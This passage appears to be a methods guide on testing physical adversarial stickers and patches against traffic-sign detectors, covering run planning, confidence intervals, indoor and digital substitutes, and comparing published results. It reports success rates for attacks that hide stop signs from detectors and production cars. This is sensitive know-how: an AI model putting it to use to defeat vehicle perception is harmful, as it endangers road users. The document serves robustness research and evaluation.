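Three hours, from 1 to 4 pm, is enough time for a useful test of one pattern. Wang's group needed about three minutes per run, but four is a safer estimate because a random order requires changing the sign before most runs.

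| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Colour chart, run past the bare pole, check of the clean sign | 20 minutes |
| Ten blocks, each with two clean and two adversarial runs | 160 minutes |
| Total | 180 minutes |

Ten blocks, each with two clean and two adversarial runs, give 20 runs of each kind. If rain stops the test after seven blocks, the tester still has 14 of each, filmed in matching light. A tester with two patterns could run one clean sign and one of each pattern in every block. The same 40 runs would then allow 13 full blocks, or 13 runs per sign.

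The tester should draw the order of each block before the session, for example by shuffling two red and two black cards. Alternating clean and adversarial signs is less reliable because the adversarial sign would always come second, in slightly later light. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes the same routine for comparing robot controllers, with the operator unaware of which one is running. A driver can see which sign is on the pole, but whoever judges the car's display can stay unaware by working from video that leaves out the road.

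A tester who measures the light on every run can also check whether the attack's effect changed with the light, as it did for Ma and colleagues' false stop sign. The tester also need not discard runs made outside a narrow range of light levels.

A test needs more than one print of each sign, however many runs it includes. With a single print, a sticker 2 cm out of place or a printer low on ink affects all 20 runs. It is better to make five copies of the adversarial sign and five of the clean one, each on its own board so that changing signs is quick. The first copy of each goes up in blocks 1 and 6, the second in blocks 2 and 7, and so on, so that every copy gets two early and two late runs.

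The number of printed copies also limits how much a result can support. Suppose a test uses five copies and the attack hides the sign in all 20 runs. If the runs are independent, the true success rate is at least 83%. If the result depends largely on the quality of the copy, the test amounts to only five trials, and the true rate could be as low as 48%. When some runs fail, the tester can check whether the failures come from one or two copies or are spread across all five.

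The table shows exact intervals for some possible results, treating the 20 adversarial runs as independent.

| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 5 of 20 | 9% to 49% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

Twenty runs are enough to tell an attack that rarely works from one that usually does, but not to rank two attacks with success rates of 60% and 75%. Twenty runs can also show fairly weak effects. If the car misses the adversarial sign in 5 of 20 runs and the clean sign in none of 20, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

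Checking the interval after every block and stopping when it looks good raises the risk of a false alarm. A tester who wants to stop early when the result is clear needs a sequential method, which allows for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tests sequential methods on comparisons between robot controllers. A fixed plan would have taken 500 trials on real robots, while the sequential methods took between 260 and 426, depending on the method and the measure of success.

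If a second afternoon is available, repeating the whole plan on a different day is better than adding runs to the first day. Runs from the same day share the same weather and camera mounting, and adding more blocks doesn't change that. The published result should give the number of runs, copies and days along with the rate, for example "hidden in 17 of 20 runs (95% interval 62% to 97%), five prints, one afternoon, 18,000 to 31,000 lux".

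## Indoor, miniature and digital substitutes

An afternoon of outdoor filming gives about 20 runs past one adversarial sign. Filming in a corridor, photographing a sheet of A4 or editing stored photographs takes far less time, and rain doesn't interrupt it. But these substitutes change the background, the light or the print, which usually makes hiding attacks look stronger.

### Filming indoors

Zhao and colleagues also ran their hiding tests with and without a pole indoors, and digitally on 10,000 test images. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign and repeats the outdoor rates for comparison.

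| Detector and sign | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors | Digital, indoor background | Digital, outdoor background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, with pole | 92.4% | 53% | 89% | 73% |
| YOLOv3, without pole | 100% | 76.6% | 97% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN, with pole | 75.1% | 67% | 93% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN, without pole | 91.1% | 81% | 99% | 94% |

Zhao's group thought the background mattered for the same reason as the pole. Detectors learn from photographs that usually show stop signs outdoors, so stickers fool them more easily indoors. In the digital tests, the rate for YOLOv3 with a pole fell by 16 points when the background changed from indoor to outdoor, which supports this explanation. The filmed rate fell by 39 points, so the background is probably only part of the cause. Sunlight and reflections may have contributed. The stickers may also have differed, because the researchers mentioned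 generating some patterns with an indoor background and others with an outdoor one.

Hiding attacks also transferred better indoors. Stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of indoor frames and 76.8% of outdoor ones. The rates for three other detectors were 13 to 28 percentage points lower outdoors.

The appearing attack, by contrast, mostly worked better outdoors. Zhao's group generated a false stop sign using YOLOv3 and tested footage of it on four other detectors. Mask R-CNN detected a stop sign in 2% of indoor frames and 56.2% of outdoor ones. The rate also rose for R-FCN, from 20% to 47.4%, and for SSD, from 0% to 8.4%, but fell slightly for Faster R-CNN, from 51.8% to 48.2%. The same explanation could account for most of this, since a weak imitation may be enough to trigger a detection by the road if the detector associates stop signs with roadsides.

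Even hiding attacks don't always work better indoors. Eykholt's prints did worse outdoors on YOLO v2, but Chen's did better outdoors than in the laboratory, as did the NaturalAE attack on YOLO v2. In the table above, the attack's rate fell 39 points outdoors on one detector and 8 on the other, so a tester can't calculate an outdoor rate by subtracting a standard amount from the indoor one.

Indoor tests are better suited to comparing patterns under steady light. The laboratory protocol in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses life-size cardboard cut-outs of people and a digital screen that shows patterns one after another in controlled light. Nothing has to move between patterns, so differences in the results come from the patterns. But a screen gives off its own light and can show colours that a printer cannot, so testers still have to check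 the printed version.

### Small prints at short range

The proportion between sign size and distance used earlier also converts a test with a small print to full size:

equivalent distance = test distance × width of full-size sign ÷ width of print

*The Outline of Deception* tests patterns that follow the edge of a sign and were printed on A4 paper. It uses 18 daylight photographs of each kind of sign, taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, straight ahead and 15° to either side. All four classifiers classified the clean signs correctly. The patterns fooled the classifier used to compute them in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%.

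A4 paper is 21 cm wide. If the printed sign filled that width, photographing it from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m is equivalent to photographing a 76 cm sign from 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 m (1.5 × 76 ÷ 21 = 5.4). The test therefore covers only the last few metres of an approach, where a roadside sign may already be out of the camera's view. To match a full-size sign at 30 m, the camera would have to be 8.3 m from the print.

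The success rate fell with distance even over this short range, and the researchers suggested that the small prints were partly responsible. But their phone took images 3,072 pixels wide, so even at 1.5 m the sign probably spanned more than the 128 pixels that the classifiers use. A full-size sign at 30 m spans only 42 pixels with the 60° camera described earlier, and the researchers did not test how the patterns work with so little detail.

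Matching the angular size also leaves other differences:

- **Focus.** A camera focused on the distant road may blur a print 1.5 m away, while a phone refocuses on it.
- **Air.** Haze, rain and heat shimmer have less effect over 8 m than over 30 m.
- **Print detail.** With the 60° camera, one pixel covers 3 mm of a full-size sign at 5 m, but only 0.8 mm of an A4 print at the equivalent distance. A 1 mm printing flaw therefore matters more on the small print.
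- **Light and background.** The photographer may shade a nearby sheet, and the scenery behind it does not shrink with the sign.

For a moving test, the tester also has to scale the sideways distance and the speed. With an A4 print, a distance of 3 m between the sign and the camera's path shrinks to 83 cm, and a speed of 25 mph drops to about 7 mph. When space is short, a half-size print filmed from 15 m is a better compromise because it needs much less scaling.

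### Model cars and plain squares

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested printed patches with a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle whose front camera supplied images to YOLOv5n, a compact detector. They computed the patches on the larger YOLOv5m, which they had trained on the same images, so this was a transfer test between two closely related models.

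They used an image generator to make the patches look less like noise, starting from images of a peacock, a dog and a bear. For comparison, they tested plain white and black squares. The car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds per test, at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 m, with three patch sizes and three positions on the sign.

D'Urso and colleagues reported changes in the detector's average score for "stop sign" instead of a success rate. The table gives their results for the largest patches, with the three adversarial patches averaged.

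| Distance | Score of clean sign | Change with white square | Change with black square | Change with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At 0.30 m, a plain square lowered the score by about 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the adversarial patches. At 0.45 m and beyond, at least one of the plain squares lowered the score more than the average adversarial patch did.

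With the smallest patches, however, plain squares left the score almost unchanged at 0.30 m, while the adversarial patches lowered it by 0.18 on average, so the pattern itself had a clear effect when it covered little of the sign. Comparisons with plain squares matter most for large stickers, which can hide a sign's lettering whatever is printed on them. Black squares and white squares also gave different results, so a tester should try at least two plain colours and compare the pattern with the more effective one.

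Other recent tests support the need for a control patch of the same size. In *RACF* (2026), a newer QCar drove indoors and braked for stop signs while software added a patch to its camera images. The attack's success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns on vehicle roofs seen from the air. The patterns' success rate exceeded that of a same-size control patch by no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector.

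The control can also strengthen a result. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes footage of a pedestrian, taken from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person holding blank paper with a score above 0.9. When the person wore an A4 adversarial print, the detector missed them for more than two seconds over the last 4 m, a failure that blank paper could not explain.

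The QCar results are weak evidence of what would happen on a full-size road. At 0.30 m the largest patch filled 14.2% of the picture, so at 0.90 m, the farthest position, it would fill about 1.6%. In a 1,920-by-1,080 image from the 60° camera, a 76 cm stop sign fills about 1.6% of the picture at about 6 m and only 0.07% at 30 m. Even the farthest QCar position therefore represents only the last few metres of a car's approach to a sign.

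The scores also leave the practical effect unclear, because the strongest patch reduced the average from 0.78 to 0.42, still above Wu and colleagues' detection threshold of 0.3. The clean sign's score ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and did not fall steadily with distance, so differences of a few hundredths between patches may be noise. A model car is more useful for testing what happens after detection, such as tracking and braking, because nobody is hurt if it fails to stop.

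### Adding patterns to real photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, built a digital test from 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, their software finds reference points on the outline and uses them to give the pattern the same position, size and tilt. It then adjusts the brightness and contrast:

adjusted pixel = α × pattern pixel + β

The software sets β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel brightness and α to the 80th percentile minus the 20th. On a shaded sign where the 20th percentile is 0.1 and the 80th is 0.5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. A white pixel in the pattern then changes from 1 to 0.5, and a black one from 0 to 0.1.

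Hingun and colleagues compared this method with a simpler simulation, which put an artificial sign at a random place on a background photograph and rotated it by up to 15°. They counted only signs that the detector had found without a patch, and an attack succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled the patched sign. The table gives average white-box success rates for 11 sign shapes, with the simple simulation first.

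| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple simulation gave higher rates in every case, but the gap narrowed for the largest patches. With the smallest patch, YOLOF looked 15 points more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in the simple simulation, but there was almost no difference with the realistic method. The researchers computed separate patterns for each method, so part of the gap between the methods may come from differences in pattern quality.

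Lighting affected the attack's success rate more than geometry did. Without the lighting adjustment, the rate rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. According to the longer online version of the study, *REAP* (2022), changing the range of rotation in the simple simulation could shift the success rate for many signs by 20 to 40 points.

Hingun and colleagues concluded that simple simulations do not predict success on realistic images. In their results for the smallest patch, however, the two methods rank the 11 shapes by success rate in a fairly similar order. The correlation between the rankings is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF, where 1 means identical order. Some of this agreement probably comes from sign size, because the same patch covers more of a small sign. Seven shapes had a success rate of 100% on YOLOF in the simple simulation, but their rates on realistic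 images ranged from 25% to 89%.

The physical check on REAP was limited to 11 signs, which the researchers photographed in four scenes with and without a printed patch, giving 44 pairs. They added a digital patch to each clean photograph and compared it with the real print. The typical brightness error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corners were about one pixel out. They measured how closely the images matched, but not whether a detector made the same mistakes on both. REAP has no record of how far away the signs were, so a tester can group success rates by the signs' width in pixels but not by distance in metres.

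*AdvScene* went further by comparing attack success in simulated views with that of printed patches. Its software builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene, attaches the pattern to an object and produces views from new positions. Across seven objects, including a stop sign, a slow sign and a speed-limit sign, the attack succeeded in 46.0% of simulated views, compared with 45.3% for real prints.

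That average combines overestimates and underestimates. From more than 3 m away and within 15° of straight ahead, the simulated success rate was 42.2%, compared with 24.7% in the photographs. The simple flat simulation came closer, at 13.9%. The researchers therefore limited their main conclusions to near and medium distances. Their physical test also used a classifier, so even this newer method does not show how a detector would perform at 30 m.

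### Using digital tests to choose outdoor ones

Digital tests are best for comparing many patterns, detectors and defences, because a full REAP evaluation takes about five hours or less on one graphics card and requires no printing. Testers can then try a few of them outdoors to check whether the digital ranking holds.

Digital tests sometimes rank methods correctly even when they overestimate outdoor success. Zhao's group changed their method to use realistic street backgrounds when computing the pattern. This raised the success rate in digital tests from 53% to 73% on YOLOv3 and from 63% to 74% on Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, the rates rose from 31% to 53% and from 43% to 67%, respectively.

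In other cases, the ranking of patterns changes between digital and printed tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns meant to hide cars from an overhead camera. Patterns on the ground around the car worked best digitally, but a pattern on the roof worked better once printed. Woo and Lee attributed this to the roof pattern staying visible.

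To check a digital ranking, a tester should print patterns from across its range, not just the top-ranked one. Four patterns would work well, for example, with digital success rates of about 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. If the digital results had no predictive value, the outdoor order would match the digital order by chance one time in 24. All four patterns should cover the same part of the sign so that one set of plain stickers can serve as the control.

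Adding a clean sign and a sign with plain stickers brings the total to six signs. At four minutes per run, the 160 minutes of filming in the earlier plan allow six runs past each sign. If run scores typically vary by 10 points, the margin of error for each sign is about ±10 points. The test could then separate patterns with widely spaced success rates, but not two whose rates differ by 5 points.

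A physical test can also be too small to rule out a digital result. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed patterns, but their results were consistent with any success rate up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. By the exact interval described earlier, ruling out 12.1% takes 29 independent trials without a success.

If the patterns rank in the same order outdoors as they do digitally, the tester can use the digital results to rank similar patterns that were never printed. The published success rate should still come from the outdoor runs. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the detectors' average score from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90.

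## Comparing results across papers

Two outdoor tests of stickers on a stop sign had similar success rates, but these don't show which stickers were better because the tests used different detectors and mostly different distances. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames over the last 9 m of an approach. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues hid it from YOLOv3 in 60% of frames filmed from straight ahead, at distances from 25 m to 5 m. The two tests overlap only between 5 m and 9 m from the sign.

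### Nine tests side by side

The table compares nine tests published between 2017 and 2026. In one, described in *Natural AE* (2020), Xue, Yuan and colleagues photographed small prints of several research groups' stop signs. In another, described in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner moved a camera towards signs pinned to a white wall. "NR" means "not reported".

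| Test | Sign | Distance and angle | Model | Goal | Result | Clean control | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Real stop sign | 1.5–12 m, 0–60° | LISA-CNN (classifier) | Chosen wrong label | 100% | Yes | 15 photographs |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Full-size stop sign | 9–0 m, 0° | YOLO v2 | Hiding | 63.5% | NR | 1 video |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | Real stop sign, width NR | 25–5 m, 0–60° | YOLOv3 | Hiding | 60% at 0°, 83% at 60° | Yes | NR |
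| Xue and colleagues, 2020 | A3 print | 1–5 m, 0–60° | Faster R-CNN | Any error | 60% and 80% outdoors (two signs) | Yes | 45 photographs per sign |
| Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024 | Printed stop sign, width NR | Distance NR, 0° | Three classifiers | Chosen wrong label | 0% to 100% | Yes | NR |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025, detectors | Stop sign, width NR | 0–30 m, angle NR | YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 | Hiding | 47.5% to 87.1% | NR | NR |
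| Wang and colleagues, 2025, cars | Stop and 25 mph signs, width NR | 50–0 m, driving past | Four production cars | Hiding | 2 of 30 combinations | Yes | 3 per sign |
| *Distilling Vision-Language Models*, 2026 | Real 35 mph sign | 0.76–4.58 m | Four classifiers | Any wrong label | 10 of 16 answers | NR | 4 photographs |
| D'Urso and colleagues, 2026 | Stop sign for a model car | 0.30–0.90 m | YOLOv5n | Lower detection score | Score cut from 0.78 to 0.42 | Yes | 15 seconds per set-up |

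The most comparable results are from Eykholt's 2017 photographs and Pavlitska's film. Both groups made LISA-CNN mislabel a stop sign as a speed limit sign 100% of the time. But Pavlitska and colleagues gave no distances or frame counts, so the two rates may describe very different views of the sign.

Distances in metres also need converting when the signs differ in size. If Xue's printed signs filled the 29.7 cm width of their A3 paper, photographing them from 1 to 5 m is equivalent to photographing a 76 cm sign from 2.6 to 12.8 m with the same camera. Xue's test therefore overlaps with most of Eykholt's 9 m range but only with the nearest part of Zhao's.

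D'Urso's group reported changes in a detection score rather than success rates. *The Outline of Deception* gives success rates, but also lists how far the classifier's confidence fell in photographs where the attack failed. Converting either the score changes or the confidence drops into a success rate requires the score for each image.

Zhu and colleagues gave no success rates for their printed patches, but they included plain patches in their digital test for comparison. On everyday photographs, the detectors' mean average precision was 50.5% with white patches and 28.3% with adversarial ones, so the adversarial pattern lowered it by a further 22.2 percentage points.

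### Check where the headline rate comes from

Abstracts usually give the best result. Zhao et al.'s abstract reports a success rate of up to 92.4%, along with distances from 1 to 25 m and angles up to 60°. That rate came from an indoor video, and the corresponding outdoor rate was 53%. Their conclusion reports a success rate of over 72% for driving at 30 km/h, but at that speed the hiding attack's success rate was only 60% at the crossroads.

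Xue and colleagues report success rates of up to 73.33% indoors and 82.22% outdoors in their abstract. The two figures come from different signs tested on different detectors, so they don't show that one attack works better in daylight. The introduction to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* gives a success rate of up to 100%, which is also a maximum over several conditions. Before comparing two headline rates, a reader should find the row of results behind each one and the lowest rate in the same table.

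### A ranking by distance that fails

Zhao and colleagues compared their hiding attack with the two leading earlier ones, using these figures:

| Attack | Greatest distance | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 m | 60° |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 m | 15° |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 9 m | No figure |

One paper reports that its method increased the attack distance by 52% and the angle by 75%. These percentages are the gains divided by the new values, (25 − 12) ÷ 25 and (60 − 15) ÷ 60. Increases are normally measured from the earlier values, which would give 108% and 300%.

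More seriously, the table ranks the attacks by the camera distances the researchers chose, and the shorter distances are not limits of the attacks. Zhao explains in the text that Chen's group took indoor photographs from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and that Eykholt's group tested within 30 feet (9 m).

Ranking attacks by the greatest distance tested can be misleading. Chen's attack would rank first because the drive in its outdoor test started about 61 m from the signs. The prints fooled Faster R-CNN in almost every frame of that drive.

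Zhao's 25 m was also simply where they stopped, and their hiding attack showed no sign of fading there.

For a hiding attack, the useful limit is the shortest distance at which the attack still hides the sign, which a reader can compare with the distance a car needs to stop. The maximum distance is of little use because a detector misses every stop sign that is far enough away, so even a blank sticker would appear to work at 200 m.

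An appearing attack does have a meaningful maximum range, because the false sign has to be large enough to detect. Zhao's table lists a maximum of 25 m for Zhao's own attack and 3 m for Eykholt's, but 3 m is again the distance at which Eykholt's group tested. Viewed from straight ahead on a cloudy day, Zhao's poster succeeded in over 80% of frames at distances up to 25 m, though its range was shorter in sunshine. The later comparison by Ma and colleagues is much more informative, because they tested their poster and Zhao's on the same detector.

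The table also describes Chen's attack as unable to transfer to other detectors, which is too strong because the "person" print fooled one of them in nearly every photograph.

### Seven signs at the same 45 positions

Xue and colleagues compared attacks more fairly by printing all the signs themselves. They made three adversarial stop signs meant to look weathered, and reproduced two earlier signs by Lu's group and two by Chen's. Soon after the 2017 dispute, Lu's group had made printed signs that did fool detectors, using large, obvious changes.

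Xue's group printed all seven signs and a clean one on A3 photographic paper with the same printer. They photographed each from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors with the same camera. They counted an attack as successful if the detector found no stop sign or gave another label a higher score.

The table lists each pattern's size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Larger patterns by this measure are usually more visible. The counts are the published percentages multiplied by 45.

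| Sign | Size of pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print | 0 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Lu, weaker | 65,801 | 8 (17.8%) | 12 (26.7%) |
| Lu, stronger | 95,381 | 34 (75.6%) | 30 (66.7%) |
| Chen, weaker | 53,989 | 19 (42.2%) | 25 (55.6%) |
| Chen, stronger | 65,736 | 36 (80.0%) | 42 (93.3%) |
| Xue, first | 35,266 | 33 (73.3%) | 27 (60.0%) |
| Xue, second | 29,362 | 26 (57.8%) | 36 (80.0%) |
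| Xue, third | 39,866 | 32 (71.1%) | 37 (82.2%) |

Chen's stronger sign did best in both places. Xue's second sign came within 13 points of it outdoors with a pattern less than half the size, which supports their claim to balance success and visibility well. Lu's weaker pattern was almost exactly the same size as Chen's stronger one but succeeded at only 12 outdoor positions, compared with 42 for Chen's. That contrast would have been less clear if the signs had been tested separately, with different prints and cameras.

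Chen's signs also performed much as they had in the original tests. In Chen's indoor photographs, the detector missed or mislabelled the stronger patterns in 73% to 93% of cases and the fainter ones in 13% to 53%. Xue's indoor rates, 80% for the stronger patterns and 42% for the fainter ones, fall within those ranges, although the two groups used different positions and possibly different versions of the patterns.

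Differences in detector and threshold weaken the comparison. Xue's first two signs were tested on Faster R-CNN at a threshold of 0.2, and the third on YOLO v2 at 0.4. The researchers did not clearly state which detector they used for the earlier groups' signs. Many of the photographs may also show views that a driver would rarely have. The total of 45 photographs is consistent with nine angles, 15° apart, at each of five distances. If so, 20 of them were taken from 45° or 60° to the side.

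Which sign did better also depended on the light. Xue's first sign beat the second indoors, by 33 positions to 26, but lost outdoors, by 27 to 36. The researchers said the second sign lost indoors because the camera could not pick up its fainter pattern in dim light, and the first lost outdoors because they had designed it with weaker lighting changes.

Testing every sign at the same positions also allows a stronger statistical test, provided the researchers publish the result for each position. Outdoors, Chen's stronger sign failed at three positions and Xue's second sign at nine. If Chen's three failures were among those nine, chance would produce a difference this uneven about 3% of the time. If the failures were all at different positions, it would do so about 15% of the time. The totals alone don't show which case applies, and both percentages assume that the positions are independent.

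Xue's transfer results need more caution. The third sign fooled SSD MobileNet v2, which they had not used to compute it, at 77.8% of indoor positions, compared with 71.1% for the detector it was made for. But they reported clean-print results only for the two detectors they attacked directly, not for SSD. SSD was also the model that could not detect a clean stop sign beyond 15 m in Zhao's tests, so ordinary misses could account for some of the 77.8%.

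### Three attacks rebuilt from their descriptions

Wang and colleagues could not reprint the original RP2, SIB and FTE hiding attacks because none of the three groups had released its code. They rebuilt the attacks by following the papers closely and consulting the original researchers. The table compares the published rates with those for the rebuilt versions. The transfer rates in the last column are averages over the same six detectors.

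| Attack | White-box, original | White-box, rebuilt | White-box, rebuilt, 0–30 m outdoors | Transfer, original | Transfer, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 47.5% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

The second and third columns use the same models and distance ranges as the original papers. RP2 and FTE came within 3 points of their published rates, but SIB's rate was 24 points higher than published. Wang and colleagues suggested that the discrepancies could come from differences in the settings used to compute the patterns, the real-world images used to make them robust, and how each group adapted them for printing.

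A difference of 24 points is large compared with many claimed improvements. Zhao's group, for example, reported that one of their techniques raised SIB's success rate from 53% to 60%. That comparison is still useful because they changed only that technique. But if another group had reported 60% for a new attack, the extra 7 points could easily have come from details that neither paper described.

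Results from a single laboratory can vary just as much. Outdoors, the success rate of Zhao's hiding attack on YOLOv3 ranged from 30% to 76.5%, depending on the style of sticker. Wang's group tested two versions of SIB, in 2023 and 2025. Between 15 and 20 m, the first hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 9.6% of frames and the second in 99.2%. An attack's name therefore does not identify a particular pattern or success rate.

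The close matches for RP2 and FTE are less reassuring than they look, because the rebuilt rates must reflect conditions other than the outdoor tests or another way of scoring. Wang and colleagues did not say where they measured the rebuilt rates in the third column. SIB's 84.5% probably came from the outdoor footage, since it equals the average of its four outdoor bins from 5 to 25 m, Zhao's range. FTE's 98.7% cannot have come from the outdoor tests, where its highest rate in any bin was 88.9%. RP2's original test covered 9 m, but its rebuilt version averaged only 26% over the nearest 10 m outdoors.

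The transfer results are the strongest reason to test attacks together. In the original papers, FTE led RP2 by 71 points. When one group tested all three attacks in the same way on the same six detectors, RP2 led by 7 points. The original rates weren't necessarily wrong, because the rebuilt attacks may differ from the originals and the original groups tested on other models.

On this evidence, a difference of 20 or 30 points between two papers is too small to rank their attacks. The evidence is too thin to give an exact cut-off, since it covers only three attacks, with mostly one attempt to rebuild each.

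### The same old models

Results would be easier to compare if every study used the same model, and researchers of sign classifiers have come close to doing that. In their 2023 survey, Pavlitska and colleagues criticised the field for mostly repeating the same baseline models and experimental settings. Of the 19 attacks they listed, 13 used the German GTSRB images, seven had public code, and 15 had some kind of real-world test. However, they found that only a few studies went beyond a stationary camera to a drive-by test.

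In their 2024 study, Pavlitska and colleagues tested whether the usual models are typical. They trained three standard sign classifiers (LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN) and five general-purpose image classifiers, each on both American and German signs, and computed faint and visible patterns for each model. In digital tests, LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, and the general-purpose models were usually harder to fool than the standard ones.

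On clean American signs, LISA-CNN scored 99.71% and ResNet18, one of the general-purpose models, scored 99.85%, so this difference could not be predicted from ordinary accuracy. Researchers who test only on LISA-CNN may therefore report an attack success rate that would apply to few other models. However, the digital comparison used only a stop sign and a speed-limit sign from each collection, which is a small basis for a general conclusion.

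For the physical test, the researchers printed stop signs for the three standard models, pinned them to the wall and moved the camera straight towards them. The table shows how often each model gave the label the attacker had chosen. No model gave that label for the clean sign.

| Classifier | Trained on | Faint pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American signs | 100% | 100% |
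| GTSRB-CNN | American signs | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American signs | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German signs | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German signs | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German signs | 0% | 100% |

The result for the same network, LISA-CNN, went from 100% to 1.7% when it was trained on different images. Pavlitska and colleagues thought the American collection's smaller size made its models easier to attack, but they also computed a new pattern for each model, which may have contributed to the difference. Two papers that both name "LISA-CNN" may therefore not have tested comparable systems.

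The physical test did not include the general-purpose models, so it can't confirm that they are harder to fool with a printed sign. The paper's text also describes three of the four CNN-STN attacks as working in the real world, but its table gives a success rate above zero for only one.

The choice of model can also change how success varies with distance. In the infrared tests of *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, the attack on ResNet-50 succeeded often at all distances from 5 to 20 m, while the attack on ConvNeXt worked better from farther away. A tester would do best to include one old model for comparison with earlier studies, and several current ones to learn how much the result depends on the model.

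### One score for all physical attacks

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, tried to put very different attacks on one scale. The 2024 revision of their survey covers 86 methods, including printed signs, clothing, make-up and projected light. Their score, called hiPAA, combines six ratings from 0 to 1:

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealth + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics

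Effectiveness is one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy under attack to its normal accuracy, so it allows for errors on clean images. Thirty volunteers rated stealth, aesthetics and practicability from 1 to 5. The economics score is higher for cheaper attacks.

The robustness rating is the least useful part for a sign tester. It counts how many of six factors a study considered (other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation), not how well the attack worked as they varied. A test at 1 and 2 m could get the same credit for distance as a test from 5 to 30 m, even if the attack failed completely at 30 m.

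The weights can also place a weaker attack above a stronger one. A 2017 patch that made a classifier label a banana a toaster has an effectiveness of 1.00 but a total score of 0.66. A 2021 patch for fooling automatic checkouts has an effectiveness of 0.72 but a total of 0.81. Stealth accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15-point gap. This ranking may be useful for judging which attack people would overlook, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which causes more errors.

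Wei and colleagues acknowledged that fixed weights can't suit every purpose. They took accuracy figures from papers with different data, metrics and set-ups, and advised readers to interpret the effectiveness rating cautiously. Combining such figures in a formula does not make the original tests comparable. For printed signs, reporting clean and adversarial rates separately at each distance is more useful than giving a total score.

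### Towards a shared protocol

Wei and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a unified way to evaluate physical attacks, mainly because printers, materials and outdoor conditions are hard to reproduce and because researchers have different aims. Some try to raise the success rate, and others try to make the pattern less noticeable.

Parts of a shared protocol exist. Eykholt's two-stage test, with fixed positions followed by a drive, is a reasonable starting point, and REAP provides common images for digital tests. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* releases its code and a set of infrared sign images. Outdoor tests to 30 m still need a common set of distances, clean controls and repeated runs.

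Researchers could compare results more easily if they all filmed one common adversarial sign, even before they agree on other test conditions. Suppose one group reports a success rate of 80% for a new attack and 60% for the common sign, and another reports 70% and 35%. The second attack has a lower success rate but beats the common sign by 35 points instead of 20, which suggests that the second test was harder. Chen's stop sign is a good candidate because the 2023 survey lists its code as public and two groups have already published results for it.

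Two outdoor tests would be much easier to compare if both reported the following:

- the width and material of the sign, the share of its face covered by the pattern, and the number of prints
- the sign's width in pixels at the edge of each distance bin, as the camera records it and as the detector receives it
- the exact model, its training data and its detection threshold, and whether the attacker computed the pattern on that model
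- the definition of success, including how the score treats frames in which the system misses the clean sign
- the start and end of the approach, the sign's height and distance from the camera's path, the speed, and the light at the face of the sign
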